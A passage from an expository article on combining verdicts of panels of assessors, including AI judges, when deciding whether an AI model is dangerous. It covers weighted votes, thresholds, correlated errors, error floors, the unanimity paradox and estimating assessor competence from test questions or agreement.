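Engineers know this as the *Chair–Varshney rule*, after a 1986 paper on combining the outputs of several detectors. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) applies it to algorithms that monitor newborns for signs of infection. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan derived the general result for committees in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997). Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give their own proof that the best rule is still a weighted vote with a threshold. Each assessor can keep a single weight,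 the average of the two verdict weights, if the organiser adjusts the threshold to account for the difference between them.

Suppose the nine assessors catch 90% of dangerous models but clear only 70% of safe ones. An "alert" now multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9/0.3 = 3, while a "no alert" divides them by 0.7/0.1 = 7. Because an alert is weaker evidence than a "no alert", the panel needs more alerts to act, and the thresholds rise from 6, 5 and 3 to 7, 6 and 5. An organiser who wrongly kept the threshold of 3 for the thousandfold cost ratio would flag 54% of safe models. A threshold of 5 would flag 10% and miss only about one dangerous model in 1,100.

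AI judges, by contrast, often accept outputs too readily. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 language models judge whether other models' outputs were valid, and a majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid ones. With a threshold of eight, the largest error across six systems whose outputs people had also checked was 14.8%. Letting any four judges reject an output cut that error to 2.8%. Part of the improvement may come from a repair of missing data, but the formula also predicts that a lower threshold for rejection works better when assessors seldom vote "reject".

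Setting such a threshold requires separate error rates for dangerous and safe cases, and averages over all votes may mislead. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studied a panel of AI judges that checked computer code. When the vote was not close, the panel rejected 7.5% of correct programs and accepted 39.1% of faulty ones. When the vote was close, those rates were 33.7% and 53.6%. Some increase was inevitable, because close votes are weaker evidence under any rule. But the two kinds of error grew by very different amounts, and a small change in the threshold can affect only close votes.

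### One vote, every vote and vetoes

If any one assessor can trigger an alert, the threshold is 1. If all must agree, it is *n*. Both are extreme for the original panel of nine, with competence 0.8. With a threshold of 1, the panel flags 87% of safe models, which makes sense only if a miss is at least 147,000 times as bad as a false alarm. With a threshold of 9, it misses 87% of dangerous models, which makes sense only if a false alarm is more than 1,800 times as bad as a miss.

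A single vote can be a sensible threshold when assessors rarely raise false alarms. Suppose each of the nine assessors catches only 60% of dangerous models but flags just 1% of safe ones. One "alert" multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 60. Acting on any single alert becomes the best rule once a miss is about 211 times as bad as a false alarm. This rule flags 8.6% of safe models and misses about one dangerous model in 3,800. An assessor might keep false alarms this rare by saying "alert" only after getting the model to do the dangerous thing.

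A veto gives one named member this power, either to trigger an alert alone or to block one. Blocking is much harder to justify. In the original panel, the base rate is 10% and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. To trigger an alert against eight "no alert" votes, one member's "alert" would have to multiply the odds of danger by about 590. Someone who catches 60% of dangerous models and flags one safe model in 1,000 meets that standard. To block an alert that all eight colleagues support, a member's "no alert" would have to divide the odds by more than seven million. Even if a miss were only as bad as a false alarm, it would have to divide them by about 7,300, so this member could overlook no more than one dangerous model in 7,300. A demonstration can nearly prove that a model is dangerous, but hardly any test can come as close to proving one safe.

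These calculations assume that assessors vote as they believe, but a badly chosen threshold can give them a reason to vote otherwise. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove this for panels with equal votes.

### Two out of three in industrial safety

Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems face the same choice with sensors in place of assessors. A nuclear reactor must shut down when, say, the pressure goes too high, and a shutdown without cause is expensive. NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, goes through the options:

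- With one sensor, a single silent failure prevents a shutdown that the reactor needs.
- With two sensors, either of which can shut the reactor down, a single false reading causes a needless shutdown.
- With three sensors and a threshold of two, no single failure of either kind changes the outcome.

Suppose each of three sensors has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of reporting a false one, and that the sensors fail independently. If a shutdown requires two of the three votes, the system misses a danger when at least two sensors miss it, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%. The chance of a needless shutdown is also about 0.03%.

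| Sensors that must agree | Missed shutdowns | Needless shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 2 of 2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

The reactor in the manual uses a two-out-of-four rule, mainly to make maintenance easier. If there were only three sensors, technicians testing one would set it to "shut down", and either of the other two could then stop the reactor alone. With four, they can leave one out and still have a two-out-of-three rule.

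Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that a threshold of *k* out of *n* generally tolerates *n* − *k* silent failures and *k* − 1 false readings. A panel of nine assessors with a threshold of three will therefore still raise a warranted alert if six of them overlook the danger, but three mistaken assessors are enough to cause a false alarm.

Needless shutdowns can reduce safety as well as cost money. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, warns that operators who stop trusting a system may bypass it, and that every restart is another opportunity for human error. People could likewise start ignoring a panel whose alerts are mostly false. Estimates of the harm from a false alarm should include this loss of trust, which is a reason to avoid very low thresholds even when a miss would be terrible.

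Ye also gives a formula for how often two-out-of-three systems shut down needlessly. If each sensor produces false readings at a rate λ, repairs take a time *D*, and a fraction β of false readings come from a cause that affects all the sensors at once, the rate is

$$6(1-\beta)^2\lambda^2D+\beta\lambda$$

Suppose each sensor gives a false reading once in ten years and repairs take a day. If either of two sensors can shut the plant down, it will stop needlessly about once in five years. If two of three sensors must agree, it will stop needlessly about once in 6,000 years, provided the sensors fail independently. But if just 5% of false readings have a shared cause, needless shutdowns happen once in 194 years, and the shared cause accounts for 97% of them.

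### Whether a supermajority is the cautious choice

Whether it is cautious to require more than a bare majority for a grave decision depends on which action needs the votes. Suppose a regulator requires six votes out of nine from the panel of assessors with competence 0.8. If raising an alert takes six votes, the panel misses 8.6% of dangerous models. If releasing the model takes six votes, four alerts are enough to stop it, and the panel misses 0.3%. The miss rate is 28 times as high under the first rule as under the second. The false-alarm rates are reversed, at 0.3% under the first rule and 8.6% under the second.

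According to *Article IV*, an analysis of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, some states negotiating the treaty wanted a "red-light" process, in which an inspection would go ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council voted to stop it. Others wanted a "green-light" process, in which an inspection would need the council's approval. The second group largely won, and an inspection needs at least 30 affirmative votes.

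The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* has the opposite default. An inspection that one state demands of another goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of all council members vote against it on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The council has 41 members, according to the *Executive Council* page of the OPCW, which administers the convention. Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, so 11 members can ensure it goes ahead by not voting. Delegates to such councils vote on their governments' interests as well as on the evidence, but the default has the same effect on a panel of experts.

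The default can also change during a process. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection that has begun continues after its first progress report unless a majority of the council votes to end it. If the inspectors later recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless a two-thirds majority votes to continue it. An AI regulator could likewise require many votes both to open an investigation and to close it.

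Requiring a supermajority for an alert can be justified if danger is rare, assessors are quick to say "alert", or a false alarm would do serious damage. In the nine-assessor example, if a false alarm and a missed danger are equally harmful, six votes is the right threshold only because nine in ten models are safe. A general preference for caution is not enough to justify a supermajority, but an organiser can check whether any of these three conditions holds.

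If a rule requires six "alert" verdicts from a panel of nine, every absent member counts as a "no alert". When two members are away, six of the remaining seven must vote "alert", and the miss rate rises from 8.6% to 42%. The formula lowers the requirement by half a vote for each absence, so five of the seven votes are enough and the miss rate is 15%.

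## Shared errors and what agreement proves

The weights and thresholds so far assume that verdicts are independent once the truth is fixed. Suppose each assessor misses 20% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, a second assessor will miss 20% of the dangerous models that the first one missed, so both will miss 4% of all dangerous models. If both miss the same 8% instead, their errors are correlated, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the formulas imply.

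An organiser who checks for shared errors should look at dangerous and safe models separately. Suppose each assessor errs on 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. When one assessor errs, the model is more likely to be dangerous, so a second assessor is more likely to err too. Their errors would then look correlated across all models, even if they were independent within each group.

### Why assessors err together

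Assessors can share errors without meeting, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each assessor is right 90% of the time about four models in five, but 40% of the time about the fifth, which hides its abilities well. Their competence averages 0.8, but because their errors concentrate on the same models, two assessors are both wrong 8% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

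Shared errors can also come from common sources. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2017) gives the example of a committee of engineers who all read the same technical reports. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can all learn the same mistake from it. Causes other than evidence can also produce shared errors. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, mentions distracting heat, which can make a whole jury less accurate at once.

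Assessors also influence each other. Someone who hears two colleagues say "no alert" may drop a well-founded doubt and say the same, so the next person hears three matching verdicts. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* discusses such "informational cascades", in which people reasonably ignore their own evidence to follow an apparent consensus that may be wrong. Collecting verdicts before any discussion prevents this, but it doesn't prevent the errors assessors share because a case is hard or because they have all read the same flawed report.

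These causes make it hard to meet the conditions of Condorcet's theorem, which requires assessors to be both competent and independent. Averaged over all cases, assessors may well do better than chance, but their errors are correlated. If we instead consider a single case and hold fixed everything that affects the whole panel, the remaining errors may be independent, but on some cases most assessors will be wrong.

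### The effective number of votes

The error correlation of two assessors who each have error rate *a* is

$$r=\frac{P(\text{both wrong})-a^2}{a(1-a)}$$

The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. In the hard-cases example, it is (0.08 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.25.

The share of a panel that is wrong varies from case to case. For *k* assessors with the same error rate and an average error correlation of *r*, the variance of that share is

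$$\frac{a(1-a)}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)r\bigr]$$

For *m* independent assessors it is *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

$$m=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

As the panel grows, *m* approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.2, the ceiling is 5; nine assessors are equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and a hundred to 4.8. Halving the correlation to 0.1 would raise the nine-member panel to 5, the same gain as adding an unlimited number of similar members.

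The formula matches the spread of the votes, but the spread does not determine how often the majority is right. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, points out that many different patterns of voting can have the same competences and pairwise correlations. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give an example with three assessors. All three are right 50% of the time, exactly two 30% of the time and none 20% of the time. Each has competence 0.7, their errors have a correlation of 0.52, and the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% for independent assessors. If instead all three are right 60% of the time, exactly one 30% and none 10%, the competence and correlation are the same, but the majority is right only 60% of the time, less often than a single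 assessor.

### The error floor

To work out how often a large panel is wrong, we need a model of how the errors arise. Turkmen and colleagues use a *one-factor model*, in which assessor *j* forms a score on each case:

$$z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,u+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,v_j$$

The factor *u* is the same for the whole panel and represents how easy the case is, while $v_j$ is specific to assessor *j*. Both follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The *hidden correlation* ρ is the correlation between two assessors' scores. An assessor errs when their score falls below $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. This cut-off gives every assessor an error rate of *a*.

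Once we fix *u*, only the individual parts vary, so the errors are independent and each assessor errs with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)-\sqrt{\rho}\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

In a very large panel, the share of assessors who are wrong settles at this value. The majority is therefore wrong whenever the value exceeds one half, which happens when *u* is below $\Phi^{-1}(a)/\sqrt{\rho}$. Since *u* is itself standard normal, the probability of this is

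$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

When assessors' errors are positively correlated, adding more assessors cannot bring the panel's error rate below a limit called the *error floor*. With an individual error rate of 0.2 and a hidden correlation of 0.4, the floor is Φ(−0.84/0.63) = Φ(−1.33), or about 9.2%. A panel of nine such assessors is wrong 11.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% if they were independent. Weights don't help either, because the assessors are all alike and simple majority is already the best rule.

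Shared errors weaken the protection of a low threshold even more. If three "alert" verdicts out of nine are enough to trigger action, independent assessors with competence 0.8 miss 0.03% of dangerous models. With a hidden correlation of 0.4, they miss 3.6%, more than a hundred times as many.

The hidden correlation between two assessors' scores is higher than the correlation an organiser would measure between their yes-or-no errors. Each verdict shows only which side of the cut-off a score fell on, so it loses much of what the two scores had in common. The table shows both correlations for assessors with an error rate of 0.2.

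| Hidden correlation ρ | Measured error correlation r | Ceiling on effective votes | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 9.5 | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 9.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 13.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

Putting the measured 0.23 into the formula for the floor would give 3.8% instead of 9.2%. The gap between the hidden and measured correlations also depends on the error rate. If assessors erred only 5% of the time, a hidden correlation of 0.4 would produce a measured correlation of about 0.15. Turkmen and colleagues avoid the mistake by choosing, for each pair of assessors, the ρ that reproduces how often both are wrong. For twelve language models answering medical questions, ρ averaged 0.55.

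### What later jury theorems recover

Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that majority rule can still be reliable if the average correlation is low enough. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state his theorem for assessors of varying competence. When all have the same competence *p*, above one half, it reduces to

$$P(\text{majority right})\ge\frac{(p-\tfrac12)^2}{(p-\tfrac12)^2+p(1-p)/m}$$

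where *m* is the effective number of votes. For nine assessors with competence 0.8 and a measured correlation of 0.23, *m* is 3.2 and the theorem guarantees an accuracy of only 64%. The one-factor model gives 88%. The guarantee is weak because it has to cover every pattern of voting that has the same pairwise correlations.

The guarantee approaches 100% only if *m* grows without limit, which requires the average correlation to shrink towards zero as the panel grows. Pivato proves a similar result for a much wider class of voting rules, and shows that large social networks can meet the condition if they are not too richly connected. That condition is plausible for an electorate, where most people never meet, but much less so for a panel of AI models, where each new member may have learned from the same text as the others.

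A panel is more accurate when its members' errors are negatively correlated. Arrhenius and Markström describe a panel in which a bare majority is always right, but the members who form that majority change from case to case. With nine assessors, exactly five would be right each time, so the panel would never err even though each assessor had a competence of only 0.56.

Dietrich and Spiekermann give a theorem for panels that face a mixture of easy and hard cases. It requires that competence on a randomly chosen case is at least as likely to be 0.7 as 0.3, at least as likely to be 0.6 as 0.4, and so on for every pair of values equally far above and below 0.5. Larger panels are then more accurate, but their accuracy levels off below 100% if some cases mislead most assessors. The earlier example, with competence 0.9 on four models in five and 0.4 on the rest, fails this condition because no cases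 with competence 0.6 offset those with 0.4. In that example, accuracy rises from 80% for one assessor to 85.7% for five, then falls back towards 80% as the panel grows, because a large panel gets nearly all the hard cases wrong.

Another theorem concerns an *opinion leader*, whose verdict each of the others copies with probability *f*. When the leader is wrong, each of the others is right with probability (1 − *f*)*p*. A very large panel still reaches the right answer if this probability is above one half, which requires *f* to be below 1 − 1/(2*p*). For assessors with competence 0.8, the limit is 37.5%. If they copy the leader 30% of the time, a large enough panel is almost never wrong. If they copy half the time, a large panel repeats all the leader's mistakes and is wrong 20% of the time.

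*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates the opinion-leader model into correlation coefficients, so that results about one kind of dependence can be applied to the other. When assessors copy the leader half the time, the error correlation between any two followers is 0.5² = 0.25. The same correlation in the one-factor model would give an error floor of about 10%, compared with 20% in the opinion-leader model. An organiser therefore needs to know why errors are correlated as well as how strongly.

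### What a split vote proves

By Condorcet's formula, if assessors are independent and equally competent, the margin is the only feature of a vote that affects how likely the majority is to be right. Sasahara and colleagues consider fourteen such assessors, each right 70% of the time, with a coin toss to break ties. The majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. A narrow vote is therefore a good reason to trust the panel less.

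But a split is not a sign that the panel has failed. Sasahara and colleagues call a panel visibly split if each side has at least two votes. For *k* ≥ 4 independent assessors with competence *p*, the probability of this is

$$1-p^{k-1}\bigl[k(1-p)+p\bigr]-(1-p)^{k-1}\bigl[kp+(1-p)\bigr]$$

The two terms after the 1 are the probabilities that at most one assessor is wrong and that at most one is right. Both shrink towards zero as the panel grows, so a split becomes almost certain unless the assessors are perfect. Nine assessors with competence 0.8 split 56% of the time, and twenty-five split 97%. Twenty assessors with competence 0.9 split 61% of the time, even though their majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases.

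Splits eventually become more common than correct majorities only if competence *p* is below 0.8. The chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like $p^k$, and the chance of a wrong majority like $(2\sqrt{p(1-p)})^k$. The two rates are equal when *p* is 0.8. Splits first become more common than correct majorities at fourteen assessors when competence is 0.7, and at six when it is 0.6. This doesn't make the larger panel worse, since most split panels still have a correct majority.

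Unusually low disagreement can be a sign that assessors' judgements are correlated. Fourteen independent assessors with competence 0.7 should split on 95% of cases. When Sasahara and colleagues simulated a hidden correlation of 0.2, the rate fell to 82.5%, and at 0.5 it fell to 63%. An organiser with a good estimate of competence can compare a real panel's rate with the rate expected from independent assessors, without knowing the truth about each case. The comparison is only suggestive, because easy cases also reduce disagreement and some patterns of positive correlation increase it.

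### When everyone agrees

A panel that is unanimously wrong looks exactly like one that is unanimously right. In the same simulations, all fourteen assessors were wrong together in about one case in 2,000 when the hidden correlation was 0.2, and one in 66 when it was 0.5. If the assessors were independent, this would happen once in twenty million cases.

Agreement can become less convincing as more people join it. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies this "paradox of unanimity" using the example of a police line-up. Experiments suggest that a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% of the time if not. Suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that witnesses then pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand,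 three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to 94%, its maximum. With ten, the probability falls to 59%, because ten matching identifications are very unlikely in a fair line-up, even if the suspect is guilty.

Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges voted to convict. Their calculation supports the rule, but they chose the rate of biased trials for illustration and assumed the judges were independent apart from the shared bias.

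The same thing can happen to the panel of nine. Suppose that in 1% of cases a faulty test makes each assessor say "no alert" with probability 95%, whether or not the model is dangerous. In the other 99%, the assessors are independent and each has competence 0.8. The table shows how much each result multiplies the odds that the model is safe.

| "No alert" votes out of nine | If errors are independent | With a 1% chance of a faulty test |
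|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 62 |
| 7 | 1,024 | 325 |
| 8 | 16,384 | 101 |
| 9 | 262,144 | 22 |

If the test might be faulty, a 7–2 vote for "safe" is the strongest evidence of safety, because the two "alert" verdicts make a fault unlikely. A unanimous "safe" vote is weaker evidence than a 6–3 vote.

Some kinds of shared error do not have this effect. In the one-factor model with a hidden correlation of 0.4, a unanimous "no alert" multiplies the odds of safety by 77 and an 8–1 vote by only 19, so unanimity is still the strongest evidence of safety. The paradox arises only if a fault affects the whole panel and produces more agreement than the truth normally does. Nine independent assessors with competence 0.8 are all correct only 13% of the time, so unanimity is a little suspicious. If their competence were 0.99, they would all be correct 91% of the time, and unanimity would be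 normal.

Gunn and colleagues suggest adding an upper threshold, above which a decision-maker treats agreement as a sign of a fault. If all nine assessors on a panel voted against an alert, a regulator could hardly raise one for that reason, but it could check whether they had all relied on the same test. If one model in ten is dangerous and tests are faulty 1% of the time, a unanimous "no alert" leaves a 1 in 200 chance that the model is dangerous. If the assessors' errors were independent, the chance would be 1 in 2.4 million. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, 1 in 200 is too high to clear the model, and adding assessors who rely on the same test cannot lower it enough.

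## Learning weights from a track record or from the votes

The formulas for weights and thresholds depend on each assessor's competence, which in practice the organiser has to estimate. The most direct way is to ask *test questions* whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know, such as whether an older model turned out to be dangerous. The organiser can then estimate an assessor's competence as their share of right answers, and their weight as the log-odds of that share.

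### How uncertain a weight is

Suppose an assessor answers 18 of 20 test questions correctly. The estimated competence is 0.9 and the weight is 2.20. But luck matters a lot over 20 questions, and an assessor with competence 0.8 would score 18 or more about one time in five. A 95% interval for competence runs from about 0.70 to 0.97, which gives weights from about 0.8 to 3.5. An "alert" from this assessor would roughly double the odds of danger at the lower end of that range and multiply them by more than 30 at the upper end.

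With *m* test questions, the standard error of the weight (the typical size of the mistake in it) is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}}$$

With 20 questions, the standard error of an assessor's estimated log-odds weight is about 0.75 at competence 0.9 and 0.46 at competence 0.6. The best assessors' weights are the least certain because these assessors make few errors from which to estimate their error rates. It takes about 170 questions to estimate the weight of an assessor with competence 0.9 to within 0.5 with 95% confidence.

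Mistakes of this size in the weights can change a decision, though small ones rarely do. In the earlier panel of two strong and three weak assessors, giving one strong assessor a weight of 0.8 instead of 2.20 lets the other strong assessor outweigh everyone else combined and decide alone. Giving the first strong assessor 3.5 lets that assessor decide alone. In both cases accuracy falls from 92.7% to 90%, which is still better than simple majority.

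A bigger difficulty is that the test may contain too few dangerous cases. If 10% of models are dangerous and a 20-question test matches that rate, only two questions concern dangerous models. An assessor who catches both could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 34% to 100%. The organiser should therefore include a much higher share of dangerous cases in the test than the panel will meet in its work, and score dangerous and safe cases separately.

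### Perfect scores and smoothing

An assessor who gets 20 out of 20 has estimated odds of 20 to 0, and so an infinite weight. That assessor could overrule any number of colleagues, and if two assessors with perfect scores disagreed, the weighted vote would have no defined result. An assessor with competence 0.9 has a 12% chance of a perfect score.

The remedy is *smoothing*, which in effect adds a few imaginary answers to each record. Berend and Kontorovich derive it by assuming that competences come from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After *k* right answers out of *m*, the weight is

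$$\ln\frac{\alpha+k}{\beta+m-k}$$

They prove that if the competences follow that distribution, no other rule makes fewer errors on average. The two parameters act as imaginary right and wrong answers added to each expert's test results. Setting both to 1 treats every competence between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. An organiser who expects specialists to be right about 80% of the time might choose 8 and 2 instead.

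| Test record | Unsmoothed weight | Smoothed, α = 1, β = 1 | Smoothed, α = 8, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions yet | undefined | 0 | 1.39 |
| 3 of 3 | infinite | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| 18 of 20 | 2.20 | 1.85 | 1.87 |
| 20 of 20 | infinite | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| 180 of 200 | 2.20 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

The choice of α and β matters most for new assessors and hardly matters after 200 questions. With α = β = 1, a new assessor has no influence, because the organiser assumes that half of all assessors are worse than a coin toss.

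### What the theory guarantees

If the organiser assumes no distribution of competences, no rule is best for every possible panel. Berend and Kontorovich therefore study two reasonable rules, one of which uses the log-odds of the estimated competences without smoothing. For a panel of five, their condition for all the weights to be within 0.5 of their true values with 95% probability requires about 5,400 test questions for an assessor with competence 0.9. The condition is very cautious, since the standard-error formula suggests that about 300 would be enough.

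The other rule weights each assessor by estimated competence minus one half. These weights are finite even after a single test question, but they undervalue outstanding assessors. A perfect assessor gets a weight of 0.5, the same as five assessors with competence 0.6 combined. Even so, Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that if the estimates are exact, this rule is at most 6.25 percentage points less accurate than log-odds weights.

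They also give a check that an organiser can run on the test scores alone. The organiser uses the log-odds weights only if the committee potential, calculated from the estimates, is high enough. A panel of five needs 2,500 test questions per assessor and a potential of about 6 to have less than a 10% chance of passing the check and then making an error. The panel of two strong and three weak assessors has a potential of only 1.88, so it would fail the check.

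Simulations are more encouraging. Berend and Kontorovich drew the competences of five assessors at random between 0 and 1, and smoothed weights did best at every number of test questions. Unsmoothed log-odds weights needed about 60 questions per assessor to overtake weights of competence minus one half. About 13 were enough with a panel chosen to make the gap between those two kinds of weight as large as possible. The simulated assessors made independent errors, and only data from real panels can show whether estimated weights beat equal ones there.

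### Estimating competence from agreement alone

Sometimes experts cannot be scored on test questions because nobody knows any of the answers. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) addresses this problem for patient records, where clinicians' entries contain errors and the true response is not available. The method estimates the answers, scores each assessor against the estimates, uses the scores to improve the estimates, and repeats.

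Suppose assessors A, B and C have each judged the same 100 models. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that each assessor is as accurate on dangerous models as on safe ones.

1. Take the majority's verdict on each model as correct. A sides with the majority on 87 models, and B and C on 79 each, so the first estimates of competence are 0.87, 0.79 and 0.79.
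2. Use these estimates to calculate how likely the majority is to be right about each model. When B and C outvote A, the odds in their favour are 3.76 × 3.76 / 6.69 = 2.1, or 68%.
3. Score the assessors again, giving each verdict partial credit equal to its probability of being right. The estimates become 0.85 for A and 0.74 for B and C.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, which they do at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7.

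| Votes | Models | Majority right, first calculation | Majority right, final calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 45 | 99% | 98% |
| A disagrees with B and C | 13 | 68% | 38% |
| B disagrees with A and C | 21 | 87% | 90% |
| C disagrees with A and B | 21 | 87% | 90% |

The calculation starts from majority rule but ends up giving A more weight than B and C combined. This change happens only in the seventh round, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". If the final estimates are right, following A gives the correct answer 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for simple majority.

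The method works because good assessors agree with everyone more often. A agrees with B on 66 models and with C on 66, but B and C agree with each other on only 58. If assessors *i* and *j* err independently and agree with probability $g_{ij}$, then

$$2g_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

Three assessors give three such equations, which is enough to find their three competences. For A, the solution is $(2p_A-1)^2=0.32\times0.32/0.16=0.64$, so $p_A$ is either 0.9 or 0.1. Competences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 would produce exactly the same pattern of agreement as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. Starting from the majority's verdicts selects the higher solution, but the organiser then has to assume that the assessors are mostly better than chance, and cannot confirm this from the votes.

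The full method estimates the base rate and separate error rates for dangerous and safe models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* sets out both steps as formulas: the 2026 paper estimates each rate as a share of probabilities instead of a share of known cases. If $q_j$ is the current probability that model *j* is dangerous, assessor *i*'s chance of catching a dangerous model is

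$$s_i=\frac{\sum_{j:\,i\text{ says alert}}q_j}{\sum_j q_j}$$

### When a group shares an error

Suppose C copies every verdict from B, while A still has competence 0.9 and B 0.7. All three agree on 66 models, and A disagrees with B and C on the other 34. B and C are therefore always in the majority, so the first scoring gives each of them a competence of 1 and gives A 0.66. Further rounds don't change these scores. B and C get infinite weight, so the panel always follows them and is right 70% of the time, while A alone would be right 90% of the time.

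Real shared errors are seldom this extreme, but they bias the estimates in the same direction. An assessor who shares colleagues' mistakes looks more competent than one who avoids them. When every assessor is wrong about an item, no set of positive weights can produce the right answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

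Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding assessors does not necessarily fix the errors caused by assuming they are independent. In their most extreme example, every assessor says "alert" half the time for both dangerous and safe models, but the assessors tend to vote together on dangerous ones. A single verdict then carries no information, but the amount of agreement in a large panel identifies dangerous models almost perfectly. A method that assumes independence ignores this agreement, so it does no better than guessing from the base rate. They prove a similar result for assessors who are individually better than chance.

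Their alternative adds a term for each pair of assessors who tend to vote together. If each pair's tendency is equally strong on dangerous and safe models, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with the weights corrected for the overlap. If it differs, the rule must also account for which pairs agree. This requires far more data, since nine assessors form 36 pairs, and each pair needs one term for dangerous models and another for safe ones.

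Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, works out how much data it takes for learned weights to beat a plain average when AI judges rate items on a scale. Learned weights lose accuracy to estimation error, which shrinks in proportion to the number of items, while a plain average loses a constant amount by ignoring differences between judges. Learned weights are therefore more accurate above a certain number of items, which is smaller when the judges differ more in reliability. Ahn's method needs several times fewer items than Dawid and Skene's because it uses the order of the ratings. On a five-point scale, it estimates five numbers per judge instead of 20. For yes-or-no verdicts, both methods estimate two, so this advantage disappears. Ahn's proofs assume that judges err independently given an item's quality.

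### Assessors who rate each other

Academic conferences often ask senior researchers to decide how much each reviewer's opinion should count. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) models this with a chair who does not know the right answers either. The chair estimates each reviewer's competence as the probability that the two of them would agree, then uses these estimates to set log-odds weights.

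A chair with competence 0.6 would estimate 0.58 for an assessor whose competence is 0.9, and 0.52 for one whose competence is 0.6. The estimates move towards one half, but any chair who is better than chance still ranks the assessors correctly and puts each of them on the right side of one half. With a chair this weak, the weights are almost proportional to competence minus one half, which is the cautious rule that Berend and Kontorovich recommend for short records.

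That is often good enough. In an example from Abramowitz and colleagues, five assessors have competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The best rule is to follow the strongest assessor, which is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for simple majority. The chair with competence 0.6 lets the other four overrule the strongest when they all agree, and is still right 89.8% of the time. The chair would need a competence above 0.962 to reproduce the best rule exactly.

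In simulations with competences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, simple majority among five assessors was right 89.7% of the time. Adding a sixth assessor did not improve accuracy, but adding a chair raised it to 93.6%. More chairs did not raise it further. The results were worse when competences could fall below one half, because a chair who is usually wrong gives the best assessors negative weights. When competences were spread evenly over this wider range, turning one of the assessors into a chair lowered accuracy in almost every case.

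The model also assumes that the chair measures agreement rates without sampling error. A real chair would need roughly 500 shared cases to tell an agreement rate of 0.58 from one of 0.52. If the chair shares blind spots with some assessors, those assessors get too much weight, as they do under Dawid and Skene's method.

Assessors can also rate each other without a chair. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, describe an earlier proposal in which ratings from highly rated assessors count for more, much as PageRank ranks web pages by the links they receive. They also warn that one rater who thinks a colleague is nearly infallible can dominate the average, because the log-odds grow without limit. Making each rater's weights sum to the same total prevents this.

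### Cutting a weight after each mistake

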